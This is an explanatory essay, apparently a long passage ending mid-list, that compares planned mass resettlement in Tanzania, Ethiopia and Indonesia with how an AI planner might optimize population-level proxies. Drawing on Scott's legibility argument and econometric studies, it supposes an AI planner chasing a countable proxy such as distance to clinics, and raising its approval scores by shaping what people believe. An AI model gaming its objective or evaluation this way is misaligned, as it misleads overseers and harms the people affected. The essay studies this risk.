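# What planned mass resettlement teaches about AI optimizing population-level objectives

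## What is planned mass resettlement, and why compare an AI planner with it?

In planned mass resettlement, a state uses force, pressure or inducement to move large numbers of people to places it has chosen. Governments have done this to bring scattered farmers within reach of schools and clinics, raise harvests, clear valleys for reservoirs, take people out of famine zones and, in some cases, separate villagers from rebels. They moved tens of millions of people this way during the twentieth century, and large programmes continued into the twenty-first.

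Villagization is resettlement that gathers scattered rural households into planned villages, often only a few kilometres from their old homes. Tanzania is the standard example. In the mid-1960s, about 86 per cent of its people lived in scattered homesteads, according to an estimate reported by the United Nations University. By 1975, more than three quarters lived in villages. People usually moved no more than 8 kilometres, according to *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025).

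Ethiopia ran two programmes at the same time in the 1980s, and accounts of the period often confuse them. *Resettlement and Villagization*, a US Library of Congress text in Country Studies, distinguishes the two. Under "resettlement", the government permanently moved people from the drought-prone north to unfamiliar land in the south and southwest. Under "villagization", it regrouped farmers into villages of 40 to 300 families, and they had to walk further to their fields.

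How much choice people had varied as much as how far they moved. A move is forced when people can't refuse, as when their valley is about to become a reservoir, or when officials punish refusal. It is pressured when people may refuse but would lose something they need. Pressure can begin before anyone moves. The anthropologist Dolores Koenig (2002) recounts in *Toward local development and mitigating impoverishment in development-induced displacement and resettlement* that when planners announced a dam at Yacyretá, on the border of Argentina and Paraguay, shopkeepers stopped giving credit and landlords evicted tenants in the hope of collecting the relocation benefits themselves. A move is voluntary when people have a real option to stay on the old terms.

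Programmes do not always stay in one category. Tanzania's government first offered schools, clean water and dispensaries to people who agreed to move, then made villagization mandatory at the end of 1969. Indonesia's Transmigration Program took volunteers from Java and Bali to new farming settlements on the outer islands. They chose to leave, but had less say in where they went because the programme assigned them to villages. Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues (2016) based their study, *Skill Transferability, Migration, and Development*, on those assignments.

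### How many people moved

Koenig notes that the most commonly cited figure for people displaced by development projects of all kinds (dams, roads, mines, parks, urban renewal) is about 10 million a year. Dams are the best-studied of these. The World Commission on Dams, an independent body that brought together builders and opponents of dams, reported in 2000 that dams had physically displaced 40 to 80 million people (quoted in World Rainforest Movement's *The World Commission on Dams Report*). The commission's own report, *Dams and Development* (2000), criticizes how little systematic data had been collected on dam projects, even though more than 45,000 large dams had already been built.

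The figures for individual countries also need care. The usual statistic for Tanzania is the share of rural people living in registered villages, which includes some who never moved because their settlements were already large enough to register. James C. Scott estimated that at least 5 million Tanzanians were actually relocated. Scott was a Yale political scientist and anthropologist, and his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) supplies much of the vocabulary of this subject. For Mozambique, Fernando's *O marxismo-leninista e a construção de aldeias comunais em Moçambique* dates the communal villages of FRELIMO, the ruling party, to 1975–1990. The figure for China is the government's own count of poor people it moved out of areas it judged unfit to support them.

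| Programme | Dates | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, villagization | mainly 1970–1981 | over 80% of the rural population in registered villages by the end of 1976 | Carlitz and colleagues |
| Ethiopia, villagization | 1985–1990 | about 13 million by 1989 | Country Studies |
| Ethiopia, resettlement | mid-1980s, with a pause in 1986–87 | 600,000 by mid-1986, of about 1.5 million planned | Country Studies |
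| Mozambique, communal villages | 1975–1990 | about 2 million | Carlitz and colleagues; Fernando |
| Indonesia, Transmigration | 1979–1988 | 2 million | Bazzi and colleagues |
| China, poverty relocation | 2016–2020 | about 9.6 million | Chinese government |
| Dams worldwide | up to 2000 | 40–80 million | World Rainforest Movement, quoting the commission |

Ethiopia's planners had meant to move many more people. *Villagisation in Ethiopia's Arsi Region* (1987) gives their target as some 33 million rural people in new villages by 1995.

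### Scott's argument

Scott asked why schemes that officials launched to improve people's lives so often went badly wrong. His answer begins with legibility, his term for how well an administration can count, map and compare the people it governs. Premodern states knew very little about their subjects. Measures, land tenure and even surnames varied from place to place, and only locals could make sense of them. To tax, conscript or help people, a state first had to simplify these local practices.

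*The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), James C. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound, returns to his example of scientific forestry. Eighteenth-century officials in Prussia and Saxony reduced the crown's forests to one number, the revenue that timber could yield each year. Foresters marked out sample plots, sorted the trees into five size classes, estimated the wood in each class using the geometry of cones, and drew up tables for a sustainable harvest. They left out fodder, thatch, fruit, medicinal bark and nearly all the wildlife. They then replanted the forest to fit the tables, with a single species of uniform age in straight rows. For nearly a century this gave steady yields at low cost, but the forest declined once the trees had used up the soil that the old forest had built. Disease, blight and storms did more damage to the uniform stands, and foresters had to pay for fertilizer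 and insecticide to replace what the undergrowth and insects had once done for free.

The foresters measured timber competently, but the harm built up in things they had stopped measuring and took decades to show in their timber figures.

In an exchange about the essay, the political theorist Jacob T. Levy (2010) distinguished Scott's argument from the more familiar complaint that planners know too little. Levy pointed out that Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by rearranging society until they can know it, and that for administrative purposes they often succeed. A planned village helps a census-taker in roughly the way the straight rows helped the forester.

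The rearrangement deprives people of their local knowledge, meaning practical knowledge of a place and its inhabitants, such as which soil floods or who will lend. Scott calls this mētis. It can be exact and still be useless to an outsider. Residents of Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while residents of Guilford call it the Durham Road. Residents know from the name where the road goes, but an ambulance dispatcher, who has several Durham Roads to choose from, needs "Route 77".

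So legibility has uses, and Scott granted that even a welfare benefit requires it. The economic historian Brad DeLong argued this more strongly in Cato Unbound (2010), using an example from the late Roman Empire. The landlord Flavius Apion kept armed men, who beat tenants when they displeased him. The emperor Justinian disapproved, but Apion also headed his bureaucracy, and the tenants had no other protector. People the state has no information about may be at the mercy of whoever holds power locally.

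Scott did not in fact claim that legibility alone leads to disaster. In *Seeing Like a State* he names four conditions that must come together:

1. administrative simplification of nature and society, which gives planners the capacity to remake it;
2. a high-modernist ideology, his term for strong confidence that scientific design can reorder social life from above, which gives them the desire;
3. an authoritarian state, able and willing to use coercion to carry the design out;
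4. a civil society too weak to resist.

Most modern governments meet the first condition, and many have met the second to some degree. Scott's account therefore depends heavily on the other two, coercion and the absence of resistance, and a state can suppress resistance itself. Koenig reports that some favelas, the informal settlements of Rio de Janeiro, were cleared only after the leaders who opposed the clearance were arrested.

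The evidence for this theory has a weakness because the book studies schemes that, in the words of its subtitle, "have failed". It therefore cannot show how often the same four conditions produced nothing worse than disappointment, or even some good. To find that out, one has to study programmes whatever their result and measure how people fared.

### The AI planner and the hypothesis

A population-level objective is a single target defined over a whole population, such as average income or the share of people near a clinic. A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for what the planner is meant to improve. Suppose a ministry wants healthier farmers and sets out to raise the share of households within 5 kilometres of a clinic. Distance is then a proxy for health, and the ministry can raise the share by moving households closer, whether or not the clinic has a nurse. Something close to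 this happened in Ethiopia, where more than 12 million people were living in new villages by the end of 1988. The government had said it was moving them to provide clinics, schools, water and electricity, but these often never arrived because it could not pay for them.

An AI planner is an AI system that chooses or recommends policies for a population in order to raise a stated objective. In late 2026 the components exist, but mostly separately. Language models read reports, write forecasting code and carry out long tasks through other software, and statistical models rank people or places. Governments have used ranking models for years. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model has scored reports of possible child neglect since 2016, to advise a human screener who decides whether to investigate. In 2020 and 2021, Togo's government extended an emergency cash programme called Novissi using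 models that estimated poverty from satellite images and mobile-phone records. Officials set the rules, and payments then followed from the model's ranking with no official judging each case, so within this narrow task the system acted rather than advised. Neither system compares policies for a whole country and picks the best, as a full planner would.

An AI that only gives advice may be closer to acting than it appears. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay on Schneier on Security that applies Scott to computing, describes AI tools that turn raw data into a legible picture and other tools that act on that picture. The result is legible to a machine or another party, but "not to the person who actually is in charge". An official who approves a recommendation without understanding what it is based on has done little to check it.

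Scott's work is also relevant to AI for a statistical reason. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University treats AI models, markets and bureaucracies as ways of compressing society into summaries that people can use. Training a model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations, so the errors fall more heavily on small groups and on people poorly represented in the training data. The model's output may not show that a situation is unlike those it was trained on.

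The comparison gives a hypothesis to test, though it does not establish that an AI planner would do what villagization did. The hypothesis is that a good part of the harm in mass resettlement came from planners optimizing what they could count without bearing the results, as an AI planner also would. The official who sited a village, for example, did not have to walk the extra distance to the fields.

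The comparison would be weaker if any of three other explanations for the damage were right. The damage may have come mainly from violence and haste, in which case a planner working under courts and elections would cause little of it. It may instead have come from ignorance. If programmes went well wherever officials happened to match people to suitable land, a system with far better data might do better than any ministry. Or the stated objective may not have been the real one. Critics of the Ethiopian government, including the human rights organization Survival International, held that it wanted control of the countryside and used services as a pretext. If they were right, its programme is poor evidence of what happens when a planner sincerely pursues a bad proxy.

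### How outcome studies infer cause

Judging whether resettlement harmed or helped people requires estimating how they would have lived if they had stayed, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore compare those who moved with similar people who stayed or whom the state treated differently. Finding similar people is hard, because volunteers may be more enterprising than their neighbours, and officials may start with the poorest villages. Migrants also tend to choose places where they can use their skills, as Boston University's *Skill Transferability, Migration and Development* notes in its summary of the Indonesian research, so a simple comparison of migrants with stayers mixes the effect of moving with the effect of choosing a suitable place.

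A lottery deals with this best. If a housing agency has 1,000 flats and 5,000 applicants and draws names, only chance separates winners from losers, so a later gap between the two groups is very probably due to the flat. The result applies only to people like those who applied, not to people who never wanted to go.

Forced programmes rarely use lotteries, so researchers sometimes compare households just inside the edge of a clearance zone with households just outside it, assuming the two groups were similar before planners drew the boundary. The comparison fails if the boundary followed a river or an ethnic border, or if the clearance also changed life for the households just outside.

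The third common design is a before-and-after comparison across groups, which economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose average income rises from 100 to 120 in resettled villages and from 100 to 130 in similar villages that stayed put. The resettled people are richer than before, but the estimated effect of resettlement is minus 10. The calculation assumes that average income would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the programme. To support this assumption, researchers check whether the groups' incomes followed matching paths in other periods.

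Carlitz and colleagues use a version of this design for Tanzania. For each district they divide the number of people living in registered villages in 1978 by the total rural population, getting shares from 0.52 to 1. They then compare people who were of primary-school age during the policy with people slightly too old or too young. They find that the gap between these age groups in attachment to the nation over the ethnic group is wider in the more heavily villagized districts. The method removes any effect that villagization had equally on all ages. It isolates the combined effect of planned villages and the political schooling that children received in them, and it cannot show whether the villagers ate better or worse.

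Bazzi and colleagues instead compare settlements where the soil and climate resembled those of the migrants' home regions with settlements where they did not. This tests how much the match mattered among people who moved, but not whether they should have moved at all.

Long-run surveys also miss people who have died or can't be found. Carlitz and colleagues know where their respondents live now but not where they lived in the 1970s, so they had to estimate how far selective migration could have distorted the result. Where a programme killed people or drove them across a border, the worst outcomes are missing from the sample, and researchers have to look for them in death records, camp reports and gaps in the census.

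## What did villagization in Tanzania achieve, and what did it cost?

At independence in 1961, what is now mainland Tanzania had more than 120 ethnic groups. The 1967 census counted 12 million people across nearly a million square kilometres, about 95 per cent of them in the countryside. Many farming families liked to live well apart. *Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard* (Askew, 2008) quotes a saying that you should build where you can only just see the smoke of your neighbour's fire.

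Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted these families to live in villages because the state could not afford to bring schools, clinics and clean water to every homestead. He also hoped that villagers would adopt modern farming methods, that elected village governments would replace the chiefs, and that people from different ethnic groups would come to see themselves as one nation. He called the programme *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood", because he wanted people to feel the same obligations to their village and nation that they already felt to their relatives.

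Julius Nyerere's 1967 policy paper set out three stages. Families would first move together, voluntarily if possible. They would then farm a communal plot while keeping their own. Finally, the communal land would become the main part of the village economy, and private plots would shrink to a sideline.

### From persuasion to compulsion

The government began with a few well-equipped settlements. It founded one of them, Gallu, on an island in Lake Victoria in 1963, and supplied it with a lorry, two tractors, a grain mill, a fishing boat and 18 brick houses for newcomers. Other families already farmed there, and in 1967 a regional commissioner decided to redistribute some of their plots. Several owners resisted, and one night in November soldiers took twelve of them to a prison island, where they were held for almost two years. The newcomers had moved to Gallu voluntarily, but the existing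 families were forced to make room for them. Almost forty years later, an official told Askew that the dispossessed families had joined opposition parties, while the settlers belonged to the ruling party.

Nyerere came to reject such expensive settlements, writing that their planners had thought of development "in terms of things, and not of people". Without the gifts, few people came. By the end of 1968, after five years of encouragement, 58,000 people lived in 180 villages. The scholar Mahmood Mamdani estimates that just over half a million had volunteered by 1970, less than 5 per cent of the mainland population, according to African Arguments' *Tanzania*, a magazine report on how Tanzanians remember the period.

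The government made villagization mandatory at the end of 1969. According to Carlitz and colleagues, it set 1976 as the target year for the whole rural population to live in villages but gave officials no guidelines on how to achieve this. District officials worked out their own methods and pursued the policy with varying conviction. Other accounts date compulsion to 1972 or 1973, probably because the large relocation campaigns started some years after the order.

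In those campaigns, officials set fire to houses, tore off roofs and removed doors and windows so that families could not go back. *Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment* (Makamu and Kazianga, 2017) describes these methods and estimates that 11 million people were moved in about two years. Officials also used hunger to get people to move. During severe droughts in several regions between 1974 and 1976, the government offered relief to people who moved. Askew reports that local officials, eager to send news of progress to their superiors, spread rumours that only people who lived in the new villages and worked on the communal farms would get food.

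By 1979 the government reported 13.9 million people in 8,200 villages, or 91 per cent of the rural population. Scholars still dispute how many of them had moved. The political scientist Göran Hydén thought 5 million was closer to the truth than the official figure of up to 13 million, while others estimate 9 or 10 million.

### What officials counted

From 1975 the law required villages of 250 or more households to register. In the standard design, each household had two acres for a house and garden, and these plots surrounded a 50-acre centre for the school, dispensary and water supply. Farm blocks lay beyond the houses, and the government chose the crop for each. A visiting official could check all this in an afternoon by counting households and seeing whether the houses stood in line.

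Tundu Lissu, who later ran for president as an opposition candidate, told African Arguments how these rules worked in his home village, Mahambe. In 1974, when he was six, officials who he says had never been to the village planned to move it to barren ground in the middle of a forest. The elders travelled to Dar es Salaam and got the decision reversed. Later that year, officials announced that Mahambe was too small and would have to move after all. The villagers then used their connections to get smaller settlements nearby demolished first, so that those families would bring Mahambe up to 250 households. That worked, but the houses were too scattered for the required layout, so officials knocked them down and left. The villagers rebuilt them in a straight line without help from the state.

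Lissu is a leading critic of the party that carried out villagization, and he was recalling his childhood. If his account is right, Mahambe eventually met the definition of a planned village, but several settlements were demolished in the process and none of its residents ended up closer to a clinic.

Officials had no comparable figure for the quality of the land. According to historical accounts, they chose sites mainly for ease of access, and Scott, cited by Carlitz and colleagues, reports that some planners looked for "blank spots" on the map. A blank spot might be empty because nobody had found it yet, or because farmers knew the soil was poor or the water unreliable.

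Officials also did not count the walk to the fields. Families usually moved less than 8 kilometres, but many kept farming their old land, and a farmer who had moved the full 8 kilometres would have needed more than three hours a day to walk there and back. In the Mwanza Region, where Askew worked, families had typically farmed 5 or 6 acres but got only 2 or 3 in the new village, including the ground for the house. The land around the villages could not feed everyone's cattle, so herds trampled and ate the neighbours' crops, which led to lawsuits. People also fought over land. One farmer told Askew that the land shortage had caused accusations of witchcraft, and another said that people had killed each other because officials moved families onto land that others depended on. Villagers also complained that crowding spread contagious diseases.

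Other losses would have been hard to measure even if someone had tried. Families left the graves of their ancestors, and officials sometimes sent members of one clan to different villages. A retired teacher told Askew that people in the old settlements had helped each other easily because they knew each other, and that stable relationships took a long time to build in the new villages.

Officials did consider some of the harm resettlement could do. They largely spared West Lake and Kilimanjaro, where farmers already lived close together. These regions also grew cash crops that the state relied on for revenue, and people from there held a disproportionate share of posts in the bureaucracy. This fits the hypothesis that planners do most harm when they do not bear the consequences, since disruption in these two regions would have reduced state revenue and taken farms from officials' relatives.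 It also counts against the idea that the government did not know moving farmers could damage farming.

Tanzania's experience cannot show, however, how much harm the same target would have done without force and haste. Officials with ten more years and no power to burn houses might have noticed the grazing problem and moved fewer people, but they would have missed the 1976 deadline.

### Schools, services and land rights

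The villages brought some of what Nyerere had promised. *Essays in Economic History and Development*, Osafo-Kwaako's doctoral thesis (2013), compares districts within the same region that had put different shares of their people into planned villages. In the short run, the more heavily villagized districts had higher literacy, more years of schooling and higher primary school completion. They still have more of some public goods, and their residents take part in community activities more often. But those residents also consume significantly less per person and consider their officials less honest.

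The schooling result may overstate the villages' own effect. Carlitz and colleagues find that districts with higher school enrolment in 1967 later villagized more, probably because officials found it easier to gather people around existing schools. The government was also expanding primary education everywhere, and national enrolment had reached almost 90 per cent by 1978.

Villagization also changed who could own land. Under customary law, clan heads allocated it. In the new villages, individual households received plots, and every adult, regardless of sex or marital status, could sit in the village assembly. Makamu and Kazianga used national surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012 to study whether this had lasting effects. They compared villages the campaign had created with other villages, usually in the same ward, a small administrative area.

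In the villages created by the campaign, landowners were 9.94 percentage points more likely to have the right to sell their land or pledge it for a loan. Access to credit was 4.02 points higher and women's land rights 3.69 points higher. Farmers there had also invested more in their land, but their yields were not substantially different.

Standard economic theory predicts that secure ownership leads to investment and investment to better harvests. The better harvests did not appear here, possibly because the new sites were worse. The comparison may also understate the damage. Makamu and Kazianga adjust for the distance from each plot to the farmer's home, so if villagization lowered yields by making people walk further, their estimate excludes that loss. The policy also affected the comparison villages, since nearly all of rural Tanzania had come under it by the end.

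Some women may have gained more than a title to land. In *Engendering Villagization*, Dinani (2016) studied villagization from the perspective of rural women in Lindi, southeastern Tanzania, and argues that they used the compulsory move strategically.

The communal farms failed almost everywhere. In 1979, when about 90 per cent of peasants lived in the new settlements, communal plots produced only about 5 per cent of the country's farm output. Villagers did just enough communal work to avoid fines or jail and saved their effort for their own plots. In Igekemaja, residents harvested sorghum for the village and told Askew they got nothing for it except tiredness. In Kisesa, half the income from the communal crop went to a cooperative shop, which closed after someone embezzled its money and goods. By the mid-1980s, all the communal farms in the villages Askew studied had disappeared.

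### The food crisis of 1974

Villagization is most often blamed for hunger. Mamdani, whose figures African Arguments repeats, wrote that Tanzania exported 540,000 tons of surplus maize in 1970 and imported 300,000 tons in 1974. He added that food production per person fell back to its 1960 level between 1970 and 1975.

The export figure is best treated as rough, since it implies that a country of smallholders exported more than 40 kilograms of maize per person. Comparing a surplus year with a drought year also exaggerates any trend. Still, Tanzania almost certainly went from feeding itself to depending on food aid within a few years, in the middle of the resettlement campaign.

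Some of Tanzania's other troubles came too late to explain the maize shortage of 1974. Uganda invaded in 1978, and the war that followed cost Tanzania more than $500 million. American interest rates rose from 10 per cent to over 20 per cent between 1979 and 1982, making Tanzania's debts much harder to service. These shocks, along with Nyerere's generous support for liberation movements in southern Africa, help to explain why the state ran out of money in the early 1980s. The first big rise in oil prices, in late 1973, came at about the same time as the shortage and left less money for imports, but it can hardly have caused a large fall in a crop that most families grew by hand.

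Price controls are a more likely cause of the shortage. State authorities bought the main crops at low fixed prices, and farmers responded by growing less for sale or by selling on unofficial markets. Some of the apparent fall in output may therefore be grain that officials did not record. Communal farming probably mattered less. It wasted people's time, but it accounted for too little of the harvest for its poor results alone to cause a national shortage.

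That leaves drought, which also coincided with the lost harvests but is hard to separate from villagization. Drought ruins harvests directly, but it also gave officials a way to move people, and Carlitz and colleagues find that districts hit by drought in 1976 tended to be more heavily villagized. Moving made a bad season worse for some families. A cattle herder told Askew that people went hungry because they had lost land and had to rebuild their homes during the rains, when they would normally have been farming. Drought and relocation probably both contributed, but nobody has worked out how much of the lost harvest was due to each.

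Askew doubts that the fall was as deep as most accounts suggest. She cites data on nine formerly socialist African countries showing that Tanzania's farm output per person grew about as fast at the height of socialism as in the years before. She adds that food production had recovered to its earlier level by the early 1980s, and that export crops declined more after the market reforms than under ujamaa. Her figures and Mamdani's may both be right, because growth averaged over a decade can look normal even if the decade includes two years of hunger.

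The long-run evidence is less favourable to villagization. War, oil and interest rates hit the whole country, so they cannot easily explain why people in heavily villagized districts are still poorer than people elsewhere. Besides Osafo-Kwaako's finding on consumption, *Three essays on agriculture and economic development in Tanzania* (Silwal, 2023) finds that households in the districts most exposed to the programme do worse today on a range of measures. Earlier poverty does not seem to explain the gap, even though officials spared some of the richest districts. When Carlitz and colleagues compared districts within the same part of the country, they found that those with higher income per person in 1967 were later villagized slightly more, but the link was not significant.

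Osafo-Kwaako tried to correct for selection with two instrumental variables, the droughts of the 1970s and the ethnic diversity of each district. He assumed that these affect present-day outcomes only through how many people officials moved. That assumption is open to doubt, because districts where the rains often fail may be poorer for that reason alone. His result is more convincing because Silwal found an effect in the same direction. Together, the two results make it likely that villagization left people somewhat poorer, though not that it caused Tanzania's economic collapse.

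### How Tanzanians judge it

Scott called villagization a "wild and irrational scheme" that was bound to fail both its planners and its victims. Askew objects that scholars reached this verdict without asking many villagers. In 2006 she and a colleague interviewed 26 people in 12 villages in the Mwanza Region, and only two condemned the programme outright. Most of the others complained about crowding, lost property and distant fields, but said they were glad of the roads, schools, clinics and company. Lesira Samburi, a Maasai leader from further east, similarly told African Arguments that people were furious when officials burned his community's homesteads, but that most came to value the services.

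These interviews are a fair objection to Scott's word "irrational", but they are weak evidence that people were better off. Only 8 of the 26 interviewees had been forced to move. Another 11 had stayed on family land that became a village, and more than half of the 26 had kept rights to their old fields and also got new plots. The interviews missed people who had left the villages for good. The interviewees were also comparing ujamaa with the market economy that followed, and many complained that neighbours now helped only for money.

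Another reason to be careful with such opinions is that the government had set out to change them. It took over all schools in 1969 and introduced political education as a new subject from the fourth year of primary school. Teachers worked from party documents, and the lessons put nation and state above ethnic group.

Carlitz and colleagues measured the effect about 25 years after the programme ended, using surveys from 2005 and 2008 that asked people whether they felt more Tanzanian or more a member of their ethnic group. The main sample has 849 people in 52 districts. They compared people born between 1960 and 1971, who could take the new lessons during villagization, with people born between 1948 and 1959, who were too old to take them.

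For each additional standard deviation (SD) of villagization, the younger group's attachment to the nation rose by 0.23 SD relative to the older group's. One SD is only about 8 percentage points in the villagized share of a district's rural population, so that share probably also reflects how hard local officials pushed the rest of the programme. The change in attachment is also modest, about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 where neighbouring answers are 0.25 apart.

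The lessons seem to explain most of the effect. It was larger among people who had finished primary school and not significant among those who had not. It was almost absent in age groups that reached school long after the programme ended. Migration between districts could account for at most 36 per cent of the estimate, even if people had moved in the way most likely to distort it.

Carlitz and colleagues then applied the same method to questions about power. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if villagization actually had no effect.

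| View or behaviour | Change for each SD of villagization | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens should respect authority more, rather than question leaders more | +0.169 SD | below 0.05 |
| Government should care for people like a parent, rather than answer to them like an employee | +0.230 SD | below 0.05 |
| Approves of one-party rule | +0.097 SD | 0.138 |
| Joined with others in the past year to raise an issue | −5.1 percentage points | 0.106 |

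The first two results are reasonably clear. The other two point the same way but could be due to chance. Carlitz and colleagues conclude that the programme lowered people's demand for democratic accountability, though the evidence is stronger for what people think than for what they do. Almost 60 per cent of respondents believed that the government had sent the interviewers, which might have made some answer more respectfully. Adjusting for that belief did not change the result on national identity.

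Villagization changed some of the people who would later judge it. Suppose a government resettles a population, teaches the children that a good citizen respects authority, and asks them thirty years later whether it governs well. A high score could mean that it improved their lives, or that it taught them to expect less say in how it treats them. In Tanzania the second explanation must be at least partly right, because the age group that was more deferential in the heavily villagized districts also had lower incomes and less wealth. Any planner, human or AI, that is assessed by asking people whether they approve can raise its score in either way, and no one can tell from the score alone which one it used.

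All schooling shapes what people value, and a shared national identity may have done considerable good. Tanzania has had far less internal conflict than most countries with as many ethnic groups. Carlitz and colleagues think this identity may be part of the reason, though they did not test this. They found that younger men in heavily villagized districts were about 6 percentage points more likely to marry outside their ethnic group, but trust in other ethnic groups did not rise and may have fallen.

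One way to check a planner's approval ratings is to ask people whose views it had less chance to shape. Osafo-Kwaako's thesis comes close to this by comparing older people with age groups that had lived through villagization without the political lessons, or had taken the lessons outside the villagization period. In these groups, exposure to the programme was associated with greater rejection of one-party rule and a stronger ethnic identity. He also co-wrote the later study, which found the opposite and attributes the difference to the age groups each study compared.

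## How much is lost when farmers' knowledge does not fit the new place?

In Tanzania, force, drought, crowding and longer walks all affected harvests at once, so nobody can tell how much families lost because they knew the new land less well. That loss can be estimated for Indonesia's Transmigration Program, which took two million volunteers from Java and Bali to the Outer Islands between 1979 and 1988. Largely by accident, some got land much like the land they had grown up on, and others got very different land.

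The Indonesian government considered Java and Bali overpopulated. The country was also the world's largest importer of rice, and officials hoped that mixing ethnic groups would help build a nation. Most of the volunteers were poor, landless labourers. The programme gave each family transport, a house, two hectares of farmland, and seed, tools and food for the first few seasons.

### Why officials placed people almost at random

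High oil prices in the late 1970s paid for a rapid expansion. The campaign group Down to Earth (2001) lists an official target of 500,000 families for the five years from 1979, which the government exceeded by 35,000. That would be more than two million people, a total that is probably so high because the official count includes some who paid their own way. Joan Hardjono, who wrote a history of the programme in 1988, said that "the land use plans developed during the 1970s were totally abandoned" and blamed a "focus on numbers". Officials put settlers on whatever land the provincial governments offered.

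Bazzi and colleagues, who quote Hardjono, report that one agency recruited the families, a separate ministry built the settlements, and the two coordinated poorly. Families from 119 districts passed through four transit camps. Within a few days, officials usually sent them on in groups to whichever settlements had just opened. In a survey of 348 families about to leave, 82 per cent knew nothing about growing conditions at their destination. Planners did not try to match people to land, and many believed that Javanese and Balinese farmers would do better than the locals anywhere.

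On arrival, families drew lots for their plots. The draw did not affect which village they lived in, but it kept the better-connected or more experienced families from taking the best land there.

Haste and the lottery produced a natural experiment, in which circumstances sorted people about as randomly as a researcher would have. To test this, Bazzi and colleagues looked for links between how well settlers matched their villages and 24 characteristics of the surrounding area, such as literacy and potential rice yield. Only one link was statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce. They also had a computer assign the settlers at random 10,000 times, and the real matches looked no better or worse than the random ones.

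### Measuring the match

To measure how well settlers' knowledge fitted the land, Bazzi and colleagues built an index of agroclimatic similarity. It compares the district where a settler was born with the place where the settler ended up, using altitude, slope, ruggedness, rainfall, temperature, distance to rivers and the sea, and the soil's texture, drainage, acidity, sodium and carbon. They expressed each difference in SDs so that metres of altitude and units of acidity could be added together. A village's score is the average over all its settlers from Java and Bali:

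A_j = −Σ_i π_ij Σ_g |x_ig − x_jg|

Here π_ij is the share of the settlers in village j who were born in district i, and x_ig is the standardized value of characteristic g in that district. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a closer match. The rescaled scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.67 across the study's 814 villages, with an SD of 0.14.

Soil acidity is one reason the match could matter. Topsoil in Java and Bali has an average pH of about 6.3, compared with 5.4 on the Outer Islands, according to Bazzi and colleagues. When rice plants turn sickly, the farmer has to work out which nutrient is lacking or in excess, and the right remedy depends on the soil's acidity. A farmer used to less acidic soil may therefore choose the wrong remedy.

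### What a bad match cost

The next table gives the estimated effect of a match that is one standard deviation closer. The crop figures are for 2001–02, when most of the villages were 13 to 23 years old.

| Outcome | Change for each SD of similarity | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Rice per hectare | +20% | yes |
| Other food crops per hectare (maize, cassava and similar) | +7% | borderline |
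| Cash crops per hectare (palm oil, rubber, cocoa, coffee and others) | +2% | no |
| Village income in 2010, estimated from lights at night | +6 to 12% | yes |

Suppose two villages have equally good land. The first village's settlers are reasonably well matched to it, with the average score of 0.67, and they harvest 2.5 tons of rice per hectare a year. Officials sent people from less similar districts to the second village, so it scores 0.53, one standard deviation lower, and its expected yield is about 2 tons. A family growing rice on two hectares would harvest 5 tons a year in the first village and 4 in the second. The difference of half a ton per hectare is about twice the yield gap between Indonesian rice farmers who never went to school and those who finished junior secondary school.

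The well-matched villages did not grow more palm oil or rubber per hectare. They should have if their advantage came simply from better roads, healthier people or more capable officials. A good match would matter less for these cash crops, because few settlers had grown them before and the work varies less from place to place, with rubber tapped in much the same way everywhere.

Another possibility is that the best farmers in badly matched villages gave up rice, lowering the average yield. Bazzi and colleagues calculated that this would explain the whole gap only if an extra 16 per cent of farmers had given up rice, all of them skilled enough to grow 4 tons per hectare. But people in badly matched villages were only about one percentage point less likely to farm at all.

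Local knowledge very probably mattered, but the size of its effect is less certain. When Bazzi and colleagues compared only villages founded in the same province in the same year, the estimate fell to about 11 per cent, and its margin of error just included zero. The effect of a match one standard deviation closer may have been nearer 10 per cent than 20.

Losses were steepest in the worst-matched third of villages, those with scores of 0.55 or less. Above that score, a closer match made much less difference, so avoiding very poor matches would have helped more than improving good ones. Knowledge of soil mattered most, while differences in slope or water had no clear effect of their own.

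### Why the loss lasted

The gap in rice yields lasted one to two decades, much longer than the few seasons farmers might be expected to need to learn the new soil. In the worst-matched third of villages, the rice harvest provided barely enough calories to live on. A family in that position can't easily risk part of its harvest on an unfamiliar method, even one that would probably work. Moving again was also difficult because other people already occupied the good land elsewhere.

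Some settlers learned from people who already lived nearby. Bazzi and colleagues compared the languages of Java and Bali with the local language around each settlement by counting how many branches of the language family tree they shared. An increase of one standard deviation in linguistic similarity raised rice yields by about 26 per cent, more than a one-standard-deviation improvement in soil and climate did. The effect was larger in villages that had received fewer settlers, where newcomers had more reason to deal with their neighbours. Neighbours who share a language may also lend to each other or help out after bad harvests, so farming advice probably accounts for only part of the increase in yields.

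Other settlers changed crops. In badly matched villages, cash crops made up a larger share of farm revenue, and revenue-weighted productivity across all crops was about the same as elsewhere. The settlers may still not have fully adapted, because this measure leaves out the cost of planting oil palms and waiting three to five years for them to bear fruit, and because many poor families ate the rice they grew.

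The estimates of village income suggest that adaptation was incomplete, but they are rough because satellites could detect light in only about a quarter of the villages, and Bazzi and colleagues converted light into income using a ratio calculated for whole districts.

### Could officials have matched people better?

Bazzi and colleagues next estimated how much more rice the same settlers could have grown in the same villages with a better assignment. Checking every possible assignment is out of the question, since there are 115,975 ways to divide just ten people into groups. They used a shortcut called a greedy algorithm. It starts with the village that has the fewest places and fills it with people from the most similar districts, then does the same for the next smallest village with the people who are left. For each village, they then calculated:

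new yield = old yield × exp(0.204 × increase in similarity, in SDs)

If its score rose by one standard deviation, a village producing 2.5 tons per hectare would reach about 3.1 tons. The method would have raised total rice output across all the villages by 27 per cent. Filling the villages in 100 random orders instead gave gains of between 16.3 and 27.4 per cent, so officials would have done better even with a cruder version of the method.

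The calculation makes several strong assumptions:

- Each SD of similarity raises yields by the same proportion everywhere, although the gains actually flattened out above 0.55.
- Each village keeps the same area of rice. Well-matched villages tended to devote more of their farming to rice, so this may understate the gain.
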